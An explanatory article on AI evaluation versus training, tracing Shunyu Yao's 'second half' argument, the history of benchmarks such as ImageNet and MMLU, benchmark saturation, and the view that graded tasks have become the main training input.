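# The "second half" of AI: has evaluation become more important than training?

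## How AI models are trained and tested

The phrase "the second half" of AI comes from an April 2025 essay by Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI. Yao argued that the field had found a general method for getting AI models to solve tasks, so further progress would depend much less on inventing new ways to train than on choosing useful tasks and measuring success on them. Critics reply that tasks matter chiefly as training material, that important training methods are still missing, or that progress is limited mainly by how reliable the systems are and how fast people adopt them. The dispute combines three independent claims, about where researchers put their attention, where gains in ability come from, and which human work is in shortest supply. Understanding these claims requires some knowledge of how developers build a language model and how they decide that one model is better than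 another.

### From predicting text to practising tasks

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model is given text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). A training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned a good deal of grammar, facts and programming, but it is much better at continuing text than at answering questions. Nathan Lambert recalls in the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* (2026) that testers of such models had to put three to eight or more solved examples before a question so that the model would continue the pattern.

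Post-training covers everything after that. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. Post-training had three steps. The model first imitated worked answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained on pairs of answers, one better than the other (preference tuning). The last step was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Calendar time is a poor guide to what each stage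 contributes, though, because the model improved again when the team later ran the RL stage for longer.

Suppose RL is used to train a model to fix a bug that a user has reported in an open-source program. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) describes a training task built from such a report as having four parts: the text of the report, a snapshot of the project's code, a container (an isolated workspace where the code runs), and a set of unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour). Some of the tests fail until the bug is fixed, while others already pass and are included to catch a fix that breaks something else.

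The model gets the report along with some instructions. The instructions in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) advise it to explore the code, make a rough plan, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source and run the existing tests, and they forbid it to alter the tests. The model then works in turns. In each turn it writes a command, the container runs the command, and the output comes back as more text. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a paper on another language model, the limit is 200 turns. When the model submits its change, the test suite grades it. The usual rule, which *SWE-World* (2026) gives as a formula, sets the reward r to 1 if all the required tests pass and to 0 otherwise, so a change that passes nine of ten required tests gets 0.

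Training then uses the score to change the model. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, a maker of coding tools, trained its Composer 2 model by drawing a problem, running a group of separate attempts at it, and updating the weights according to the quality of each solution. In effect, the model becomes more likely to take the actions in successful attempts and less likely to take those in failed ones. Nobody shows the model the correct fix at this stage. Cursor never trained on the same problem twice, so the procedure uses up tasks quickly. The scale can also be large. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3-Coder model with 20,000 environments running in parallel.

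Developers can prepare a model for RL by first having it imitate recorded work. Trinity Large learned from recordings of whole coding sessions, with the edits, tool calls and test results in order. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the aim was to teach the cycle of editing, running and testing in addition to the finished answer.

### Benchmarks, environments and evaluation setups

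A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It uses much the same material as training, but researchers use it to compare models. MMLU, for example, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Chief executives now cite MMLU scores to shareholders. The answers have to stay out of the training data. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* calls this perhaps the most important rule in machine learning, one that every first-year student learns.

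Pretraining on the internet has made the rule harder to follow. Moritz Hardt points out in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that testers no longer know or control what a model saw before the test. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark made of bug reports like the one above, had this problem. Cursor's researchers note that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that leading models could produce the official fixes from memory.

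An environment consists of a task, the tools and simulated surroundings a model uses to attempt it, and a way to score the result. The bug report, the container and the tests make up one environment. The same environment can be used for training, where the score is used to update the model's weights, or for testing, where the score is only recorded. Lambert sees developers moving toward writing the code once and using it for both. This makes it hard to compare the importance of evaluation and training, because a person who builds a good coding environment contributes to both.

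The evaluation setup, which is easier to overlook, consists of the assumptions behind a test: who takes part, what the model remembers between tasks, and how the tester scores success. In a typical benchmark of 500 bug reports, the model attempts each one alone and with no memory of the others, and the tester averages the results. A programmer at work can ask what a report means, and knows the code far better by the fortieth bug than at the first.

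Cursor's researchers measured some of the ways public coding tests differ from everyday programming work. They built a private benchmark, CursorBench, from their own engineers' sessions. Its median task involves 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks from the SWE-bench family, but its median request is only 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055. In one task, an engineer complains of seeing an error message about failure after three tries, even though the second and third tries succeeded. The cause was a fault in a separate build tool, and the logs included with the request contained unrelated warnings that suggested other causes. Cursor chose the tasks and sells a coding product, so the gap may be larger or smaller for programming in general.

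Even with the tasks and the setup fixed, a score depends on more than the model. One factor is the harness, the program of prompts, tools and memory management that surrounds the model. In Lambert's most extreme example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one environment in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. Longer time limits alone raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 6 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work.

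### How shared tests came to organise the field

Shared benchmarks arose in large part from a funding problem. In the 1960s, John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation so unfavourably that funding stopped for decades. Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that there was hardly any evaluation in the late 1970s, and the AI boom of those years ended in a long slump. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, restarted funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising measured results. Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme could have won support in America at the time.

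Wayne enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to prepare shared speech data, and judged the programme by how well systems recognised it. One early dataset was TIMIT, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as about five hours of speech, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, already divided into training and test data. The linguist Mark Liberman calls this arrangement the common task method. Competitors work on the same task with the same training data, and a referee runs each entry on test data that none of them has seen. The method began as a safeguard against fraud, but it also helped rival groups learn from one another, because everyone could see which techniques lowered the error rate.

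The most famous result of this approach came in image recognition. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009, supplied an annual contest with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. The right label was missing from its top five guesses on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Few researchers in the field had favoured neural networks before then, but within a few years nearly every serious entrant used them. A training method won the contest, but without the benchmark researchers could have disputed the size of the win. Yao's essay later compared how often researchers cite methods and the benchmarks behind them.

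ImageNet continued to guide research for nearly a decade as researchers competed on the same public images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the scores were still meaningful after so much reuse, using a new test set built the same way as the old one. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but models that had improved on the old images improved even more on the new ones. Hardt concludes that, in general, model rankings carry over from one dataset to another far better than scores do.

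Machine learning follows what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), borrowing Hardt's phrase, calls an "iron rule": researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best earlier score. This creates a loop: a method raises the score, other groups adopt and refine it, the best models cluster near the top, and somebody writes a harder test. Scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, eventually reached about 99.87%. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, lasted less than a year, and SuperGLUE, the replacement meant to last longer, lasted an even shorter time, according to Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI*. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) treats the 91.8% scored by its successor o1 in December 2024 as the effective end of that test. The same paper reports that the top score on a coding benchmark rose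 from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026.

The loop ends in saturation, when top models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a saturation index, exp(−R²). R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores, s₁ − s₅, divided by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when the models clearly differ. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated.

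The exact count of saturated benchmarks is uncertain because it depends on how the standard error is computed. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute it as though each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. For a 400-question test on which the best model scores 91% and the fifth-best 89%, this rule gives a saturation index of about 0.96, which is very high. Counting all 400 questions gives about 0.41, which is only moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation class. The index can also be high when the leading models are stuck at similar low scores, which a better method might raise. Keeping test questions secret made no detectable difference to saturation, but this finding is weak because the sample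 included only four private benchmarks.

Scores on saturated tests rarely reach 100%. Lambert observes that most stop at 90% to 95% because some of the official answers are wrong. For example, Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be very hard, includes a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element that chemists expect to be a reactive solid.

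### A complaint from 2012

Criticism of the loop is much older than Yao's essay. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Kiri Wagstaff (2012) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told ICML, one of the field's main conferences, that much of its research had lost contact with problems that people outside the field cared about. Wagstaff reviewed 152 papers from the previous year's meeting and found experiments in 148. Of those, 34 used only synthetic data or datasets from the UCI archive, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, and only one interpreted its results in terms of the subject that the data came from. As far as Wagstaff could tell, years of competition over the archive's iris and mushroom data had done nothing for botany or mycology. Standard metrics hid this problem because they didn't show whether a result was good enough for practical use. An accuracy of 80% may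 be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat will want at least 99%.

Wagstaff proposed that researchers measure effects directly where they can, in money, lives, time or effort saved; that experts from outside help to define the problems and publish short comments on the results; and that likely impact count when researchers choose what to work on. The paper also set six "Impact Challenges":

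- a law or legal decision that relies on a machine-learning analysis
- $100 million saved through better decisions
- a conflict between nations averted by good translation
- a 50% cut in computer break-ins
- a life saved by a recommended diagnosis or treatment
- a 10% rise in one country's Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income

None of these specifies a dataset or a technique, and none asks a machine to outperform a person.

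The conference gave the paper a plenary session, and not everybody agreed with it. The blog post *Machine Learning already matters* (2012) replied that CALO, a research project on office assistants that Wagstaff had used as an example, had become the basis of Apple's Siri. Another attendee wrote in *Machine Learning as Engine Design* (2012) that the talk was popular and made some good points, but that anyone who shared its view of the field would have had little reason to attend. Wagstaff did not claim the complaint was new, and quoted a similar one about the Irvine datasets that Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, had made in 1992.

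Wagstaff objected that reviewers rewarded new algorithms and gave little credit for finding a problem worth solving or for getting anyone to use the solution. She also listed the algorithms' difficulty as an obstacle, since applying one to a new problem still took someone with the training of a PhD. Her argument did not depend on the algorithms already being good enough, whereas Yao's, thirteen years later, starts from the claim that a single general method now works across very different tasks.

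## The argument that evaluation now matters more than training

Shunyu Yao published the essay *The Second Half* in April 2025, after giving a version of it as a talk at Stanford and Columbia. As a doctoral student, he led the work on ReAct, a widely used method for getting a language model to act, and helped create SWE-bench and other benchmarks. At OpenAI he worked on Operator and Deep Research, two products that carry out tasks on the web. In December 2025 he became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). He is not the Shunyu Yao profiled by Tech Buzz China (2026), a former physicist who worked at Anthropic and then Google DeepMind.

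Yao's argument has six steps:

1. A single recipe (language pretraining, scale, and reasoning combined with action, trained with RL) now solves many different kinds of task.
2. The recipe makes most methods designed for one particular task redundant.
3. Writing harder benchmarks doesn't help for long, because the recipe solves each new one sooner.
4. AI has nevertheless had little effect on the economy.
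5. The cause is that evaluation setups differ from real work in basic ways.
6. Researchers should therefore build new setups, then solve them with the recipe or add to the recipe where it falls short.

### What citation counts show about the first half

Yao starts with the decades before the recipe. When he asked a Stanford class to name the most influential AI papers, the answers included AlexNet, GPT-3 and the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. These are all methods or models, not benchmarks. He also points out that ImageNet, which he considers arguably the most influential benchmark, has less than a third as many citations as AlexNet. The Transformer paper has more than 160,000, while the report on WMT'14, the translation contest that supplied its main test, has about 1,300. Yao thinks this is because methods used to be harder to invent and more widely useful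 than benchmarks. Turning chess or translation into a benchmark took little insight, and the Transformer spread from translation to vision, RL and many other areas.

However, citation counts understate the use of datasets. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) examined 500 papers from a medical-imaging conference and found that a surprising number referred to public data without formally citing it. Some gave a web link in a footnote, and others gave just the dataset's name. Even formal citations can go to the wrong paper. According to *Graph Learning Indexer* (2022), the paper that makes a benchmark popular is often not the one that introduced it, and may collect most of the citations. ImageNet's count is similarly incomplete because its annual contest has a separate paper from 2015.

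Methods papers also collect more citations than other work in fields outside AI. In *Nature*'s *The top 100 papers*, a ranking of the most-cited research since 1900, the vast majority of entries describe experimental methods or software, and first place goes to a 1951 technique for measuring protein in a solution. Few biologists would conclude that this technique mattered more than the structure of DNA. *Nature* published a similar ranking for the present century in April 2025. The Transformer paper came seventh and the AlexNet paper eighth, according to the University of Toronto's *Three papers authored by U of T computer scientists*. The paper on ImageNet, a dataset used as a benchmark, also made the top 25, according to *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century*, by the blogger chhsu135 (2025).

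Citations are best as a measure of credit, and machine-learning researchers have been slow to give credit for data. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes a long habit of treating work on data as an "engineering exercise". Yao's figures therefore support his claim about where researchers directed their attention, but they can't show where the gains in ability came from. AlexNet's inventors needed ImageNet both to train their network and to prove that it had won, and citation counts can't divide the credit between those two uses.

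### How RL came to work on many tasks

Yao summarizes what changed as "RL finally works." He divides RL into three parts: the algorithm, the environment and the priors, which are what the agent knows before RL begins. In the bug-fixing example from the previous section, the algorithm is the rule that makes successful attempts more likely, the environment is the container with its code and tests, and the priors are what the model learned about programming in pretraining. A model without priors would type nonsense into the container and almost never pass the tests, so the algorithm would have almost no successes to reinforce.

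For a long time, RL researchers worked mostly on the algorithm. Yao says the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, has almost nothing on the other two parts. OpenAI's early plan gave more weight to environments. The company released Gym, a standard set of games for RL, and then tried to turn the web and the whole computer into games through its World of Bits and Universe projects. Its agents learned to play the video game Dota and to control a robot hand, but skill in one domain didn't carry over to another, and RL never came close to mastering ordinary computer use.

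One participant in a Hacker News discussion of *The Second Half* (2025) objected that OpenAI never "solved" Dota, because its system played a cut-down version of the game against professionals who had no time to study the system. Another replied that we want AI to find strategies people don't expect. The objection fits OpenAI's one-on-one exhibition in 2017 better than its five-on-five victory over the world champions in 2019, although that match also restricted the choice of characters. The objection has little bearing on Yao's argument, since he cites Dota as an example of a skill that failed to transfer.

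Yao thinks the missing part was the priors, and that language pretraining supplied them. GPT-3 had learned enough common sense from text that OpenAI could turn it into WebGPT, which searched the web, and later turn an improved version into ChatGPT. Pretraining helped much less with playing games or controlling a computer, which are less like internet text. Yao ran into this problem in 2019 with CALM, an agent he built on GPT-2 to play text adventures. It needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned didn't help it play the next one.

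People do far better at a new game on the first try. Yao attributes this to their ability to reason as well as choose commands such as "open chest 3 with key 1". They can reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon, that none is in sight, and that a locked chest might hold one. ReAct gave language models the same option. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and writes another thought. On stage in June 2026, Yao recalled a night in July 2022 when he connected a Google language model to Wikipedia through an interface he had coded by hand, and it answered a question by consulting a page over several turns. A translated transcript appears in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026).

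### The puzzle of the empty boxes

In classical RL theory, letting an agent think looks like a terrible idea, and Yao explains why with a puzzle. Someone must choose one of two boxes, one of which holds $1 million while the other is empty. Choosing at random is worth $500,000 on average. Now add n more empty boxes. The average falls to

$1,000,000 / (2 + n),

which is $100,000 with eight extra boxes and $1,000 with 998. As n grows without limit, the value goes to zero. Thoughts resemble the empty boxes: there is practically no limit to the sentences an agent could write, and none of them opens a chest. An agent that explores at random would spend all its time on them.

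But the formula holds only if the player chooses at random, and a pretrained model's thoughts are not random. The model was trained on a vast amount of text in which people reason their way to a decision, so it is far more likely to produce a thought about finding a weapon than a string of unrelated words. Yao's explanation is that a player has met the empty boxes throughout life in other games, and that choosing them prepares the player to pick the box with the money.

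The puzzle also understates the value of thinking. An agent can still act after it has finished a thought, whereas opening an empty box ends the game. If a few sentences of reasoning raise the chance of picking the right box from 50% to 90%, they raise the expected winnings from $500,000 to $900,000, so thinking is worthwhile if it costs less than $400,000. An agent can also think more about hard decisions than easy ones, which is the flexibility Yao means by variable computing effort at the time of use.

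Yao apologises for not fully making sense of this, and his evidence is historical rather than experimental. CALM failed and later agents succeeded, but the later agents also used much larger models and far more text. Still, he firmly concludes that researchers had their priorities backwards. In his view, priors matter most, the environment comes next (with reasoning added to the available actions), and the algorithm may be the most trivial part. He credits this combination with OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and agents that operate a computer.

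### The olympiad claim

To show how general the recipe is, Yao lists software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, mouse-and-keyboard work and long-form question answering. He also writes that AI had reached gold-medal level at the international olympiads for school students in programming (IOI) and mathematics (IMO).

The claim was accurate for programming. OpenAI had reported in February 2025 that its o3 model scored above the gold threshold on the 2024 problems while keeping to the contest's submission limit. The claim was premature for mathematics. The best public result in April 2025 was still that of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which had together scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 problems, one point below gold. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them, while contestants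 get two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind had also claimed gold-medallist performance for AlphaGeometry 2 in February 2025, but only in geometry. Both systems were specialised for mathematics, so they would have been poor evidence for a general recipe even if they had reached gold.

The claim came true three months later, in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model working in ordinary language and within the time limit had scored 35 of 42 on that year's problems, enough for gold. Yao's example was wrong when he published it, but these results strengthened his premise about general models.

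Reliability was a more common complaint in the Hacker News discussion. One programmer wrote that Anthropic's Claude could handle a small project but became confused as the project grew, and then made new mistakes while correcting old ones. Another participant suggested that the problem was partly the code, whose meaning often depends on assumptions that nobody has written down. These are anonymous impressions of models from early 2025, and coding scores have risen enormously since then. But those scores come mostly from separate tasks, which don't test the same thing as a project that grows over months, and Yao's fifth premise is about this difference.

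### Why a method for one task loses its value

Yao illustrates the second premise with hypothetical numbers. A researcher's new method for a particular task might improve results by 5%, while the next o-series model improves them by 30% without targeting that task. OpenAI's programming results provide a real case. For the 2024 olympiad, the company built a special version of o1 with hand-designed strategies for choosing which solutions to submit. It placed in the 49th percentile under contest rules and reached gold only when OpenAI relaxed those rules. The later o3 reached gold under the normal submission limit without any of those strategies.

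Sutton had made a similar argument in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he argued, researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into a system, which helped for a while. Then a general method based on search or learning overtook it by using more computing power. Yao gives much the same warning to the inventors of task-specific methods. However, Yao's recipe depends on priors learned from human writing, while Sutton wanted agents that make discoveries for themselves rather than merely contain what people have already discovered.

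The second premise makes work on methods for single tasks less attractive, but it does not make training a smaller source of ability. If the next model improves a score by 30%, that gain comes from more pretraining, more RL, or a better version of either. Yao's comparison also leaves out cost. A small university group can produce the 5% method, while only a few companies can train the next general model, so his advice to change direction is strongest for researchers outside those companies.

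Yao supports the third premise, that benchmarks are saturated ever sooner, with a chart by his OpenAI colleague Jason Wei, but he is more interested in how people respond. He imagines someone who turned human exams into a very successful benchmark in 2021 and saw it saturated three years later. He guesses that this person will write a much harder exam, a response he calls inertia. A participant in the Hacker News discussion was not worried, arguing that saturation will continue but that there is room for more diverse benchmarks, one of which will probably cover whatever Yao thinks is missing. Yao would probably agree that somebody can write such a test, but he worries that researchers rarely notice the assumptions they would have to drop to write it.

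### The utility problem

Yao writes that AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go and done better than most people on law and college-entrance exams, yet the world hadn't changed much, "at least judged by economics and GDP". He calls this the utility problem and considers it the most important problem in AI. He suggests that the cause "might be deceptively simple", namely that tests differ from real work in many basic ways, and he discusses two of these differences, autonomy and independence.

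Tests assume autonomy when they give a model its instructions, leave it to work alone and score the result. This assumption lets the test run automatically, but a customer with a problem exchanges questions and answers with a company rather than sending one enormous message and waiting ten minutes for a complete solution. Yao mentions two benchmarks that drop the assumption: Chatbot Arena, in which real people talk to the models, and tau-bench, which simulates a customer. The assumption is more realistic for some kinds of work than for others. A manager who gives an agent a well-described bug and looks only at the finished fix is using it much as an ordinary benchmark does.

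The second assumption is that tasks are independent, as in the benchmark of 500 separate bug reports described earlier. Yao uses the statistical abbreviation "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) and objects to the assumption of independence. He writes that engineers at Google get better as they become familiar with the company's code, while an AI agent may fix many bugs in the same code without becoming more familiar with it.

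Two imaginary agents show how much this can matter. Agent A solves 60% of tasks, however many it has already done. Agent B learns from its memory of earlier tasks, improving steadily from 40% at the start to 90% by the 500th task. If the tester wipes the memory before every task, B stays at 40% and A wins. If the agents keep their memories and do the 500 tasks in order, B averages 65% and solves about 325 tasks to A's 300.

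| Tasks attempted | Solved by A | Solved by B | B's success rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 50% |
| 200 | 120 | 100 | 60% |
| 300 | 180 | 165 | 70% |
| 400 | 240 | 240 | 80% |
| 500 | 300 | 325 | 90% |

B does better on each task from about the 200th onward, but its total doesn't catch up until the 400th. A test that kept memory but stopped after 300 tasks would still lead an employer who plans to use the agent for years to choose the wrong one. The tasks must also have something in common for memory to help. Existing benchmarks could meet this requirement quite well. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes its 500 bug reports from only 12 software projects.

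Testers have good reasons to follow the convention of running tasks separately. If each task takes ten minutes, a laboratory with enough computers can run 500 at once and finish in ten minutes, whereas running them in sequence takes about three and a half days. A single sequence also provides only one example of how the agent learns, and a lucky early success may affect everything after it, so a careful tester would repeat the run with the tasks in different orders. Yao attributes the convention to habit and a lack of courage, but the extra time and repeated runs are surely part of the reason.

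### Whether unrealistic tests explain the missing effects

Other researchers agree that the assumptions behind a test deserve more attention. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that a score isn't a direct measurement of ability. Anyone who treats it as one is relying on a theory, usually unstated, of what it means to be capable at the task. They show experimentally that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions, and they propose an Evaluation Card for recording those assumptions. Their argument concerns what people can conclude about a model from its score, while Yao makes the bolder claim that unrealistic evaluation setups are the root cause of AI's small effect on the economy.

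That claim needs a further premise about incentives, which is that researchers improve what their benchmarks measure and neglect the rest. Without it, an unrealistic test can explain why a high score is a poor predictor of usefulness, but not why the model is less useful. Yao makes this case most clearly for memory. He writes that methods for long-term memory exist, but academics have no proper benchmarks to justify the need for them. In the example above, a team that found a way to turn agent A into agent B would have to report that its method lowered the score on a standard benchmark from 60% to 40%, and few reviewers would welcome that paper.

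Incentives of this kind are a plausible explanation, but there are others. Models may make too many mistakes, or companies may be slow to reorganise their work, and a better benchmark would do little to speed up that reorganisation. Tests can also underestimate models. A programmer in the Hacker News discussion found that assistants did better in daily use than on evaluations, because many everyday questions about code require recognising a familiar pattern rather than thinking deeply. Someone replied that this just meant easy tasks are easy. Perhaps so, but if easy tasks fill much of the working day, a benchmark of hard ones will understate how useful a model is.

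### New tests as a source of new methods

Yao proposes a new loop to replace the old one. Researchers devise setups or tasks that reflect usefulness in the real world, solve them with the recipe, and add new components where the recipe isn't enough. He thinks new methods are still needed, and wants the new setups "so that we are forced to invent new methods beyond the working recipe". He advises anyone who has invented a small improvement to find an assumption whose removal breaks the recipe, since a method that makes it work again will be worth having.

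This complicates his best-known sentence, that evaluation becomes more important than training. He plainly means that attention will move from solving problems to defining them. He also treats defining problems as the scarce work when he recommends a mindset closer to a product manager's. But he never says that gains in ability will come from evaluation instead of training. Models still improve through training, and the evaluation setup determines which improvements people try to make.

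History gives some reason to doubt that tests will lead training in this way. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert writes that popular evaluations reflect the training practices and goals of their time. When developers used post-training mainly to improve conversation, the prominent tests compared chat answers. Developers then found that post-training could improve many other skills, and the tests broadened. Current tests concentrate on hard reasoning and tool use because developers are training for those skills. Yao could accept this account and count it as a further case of inertia. If testers measure only what developers already train, nobody will measure a skill such as learning on the job until somebody has a way to train it, and fewer people will look for a way if no test rewards the skill.

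### Yao's restatement in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Yao returned to the subject at a Tencent conference in Beijing, in a conversation with Dowson Tong, who runs the company's cloud business. He thought people were now overusing the term "second half". For decades, he said, the hard part had been finding good methods, and developers needed a separate one for each problem. AlphaGo, for example, could play Go but was useless for translation. Pretraining and post-training had since given developers a "universal hammer", and the hard part had become finding good problems to use it on.

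*姚顺雨答：腾讯AI真的慢了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), points out that Yao changed his definition of the second half. At OpenAI he said it begins when evaluation becomes more important than training, and at Tencent he said it begins when problems become harder to find than methods. The definitions are compatible, because a benchmark is one way of stating a problem, but the newer one is broader. It includes the environment an agent works in, since an agent without a food-delivery tool can't order dinner, and what Yao called context, the information a company holds about what its users are doing. Yao said Tencent's many products and users gave it a massive advantage. The argument therefore suits his employer, which is a reason to look for support from other sources but not to think it false.

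He said the most critical part of post-training is setting up the right evaluations, based on actual products and real use. He criticised a tendency in China to chase leaderboard rankings. He saw some value in public benchmarks, but thought developers easily overfit to them, so that a model gets better at the test without getting better at the work. Benchmark questions are typically long, precise and self-contained, whereas real users write a sentence or two, often vaguely, and then keep asking follow-up questions. Cursor's researchers found a similar difference in length between their engineers' requests and public coding tests.

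Tencent had released a preview of its Hunyuan 3 model partly to collect such evidence. Yao said that user feedback exposed basic faults that leaderboards had missed, and that his team fixed them for the official version. The feedback, he said, also pointed to abilities that were worth testing but had no benchmark yet. His example was learning from material supplied in the conversation, which a Tencent benchmark called CL-bench tests.

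Building tests from real use was partly an organisational problem. Tong explained that if the evaluation doesn't capture what the product team regards as a good experience, training pulls the model in the wrong direction and the product behaves unpredictably. Yao added that model developers naturally want the most powerful model, while product developers want satisfied users. Before Tencent's own pretraining was ready, he sent his strongest post-training staff to help with its chatbot, Yuanbao, and had to work hard to explain the decision to his engineers. He considered trust between the teams the hardest part of the effort and, although he advocates better measurement, praised Tencent for running on trust and not only on metrics.

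Yao's description of his own work also suggests that training still matters a lot. His team completely rebuilt the infrastructure for pretraining and RL, and made very large changes to its data and evaluations. He found only the algorithm relatively simple, as he had written in 2025. Many other decisions, such as whom to hire and when to release a model, had no clear formula and depended on taste.

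In *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (Deng, 2026), he described the second half as "just starting" and compared the moment to the arrival of personal computers in the 1970s. He also expected more variety. For several years, he said, everyone had followed the same path from pretraining to post-training to coding agents, and he found so much copying uninspiring. He wanted Tencent to build a balanced organisation that worked on basic models, products and new research paradigms, and to put resources into exploration even when the results were uncertain. He thought China was not yet doing enough of such exploration.

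## The argument that tasks have become the main training input

Yao values a good task mainly for what it shows about a model's usefulness. Other researchers share his premise that one general method now works, but value tasks because models learn from them. On this view, RL can improve a model at almost anything given enough well-graded tasks, so the supply of those tasks limits progress. Anyone who writes a good test has also written training material, so evaluation and training become a single activity.

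### Verifier's law

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a moment. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei, the colleague whose chart of benchmark saturation Yao used, bases a general claim about training on this difference. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for most people would take years.

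People can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Once somebody has written an answer key for a mathematics contest or a thorough set of tests for a program, a computer can check thousands of attempts cheaply. Wei therefore treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an RL environment. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which depends on five conditions:

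1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. A checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. The score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The score ranks solutions from better to worse instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's evidence is mostly historical. Almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few of the cases that would test the law, in which researchers tried equally hard on tasks that are difficult to check.

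Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached a similar view by comparing AI with earlier computing. Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s the best way to predict which jobs computers would change was to ask whether the work could be written as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now, Karpathy argues, the best question is whether a computer can verify the result, because a model can practise work that a computer can check. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's three conditions for practice: the environment must be resettable, efficient (so that a model can make many attempts) and rewardable. The first condition, which isn't on Wei's list, rules out a lot of ordinary work. A salesperson can't repeat the same meeting with the same client, so a developer who wants a model to practise selling has to simulate the client.

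### How a test becomes an environment

Early in 2026, Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, published what they had learned from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which a model has to summarise sales data. An exercise of this kind from an office-skills exam would become an environment in six steps:

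1. The builder writes the task: create a pivot table that shows revenue by region.
2. The builder saves a starting state, here a workbook of raw sales figures, so that every attempt begins from an identical copy.
3. The builder gives the model tools, such as mouse clicks and typing, or commands that change the workbook directly.
4. The builder writes a grader, which compares the finished table with a reference solution.
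5. The developer runs the model on the task many times, and the grader scores each attempt.
6. The training program uses the scores to update the model's weights.

Most customers want the sixth step, which benchmarks leave out. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Developers also use environments to collect successful attempts that a model can learn to imitate. Imitation needs only one good attempt per task, so it suits tasks that a builder can't write a reliable grader for.

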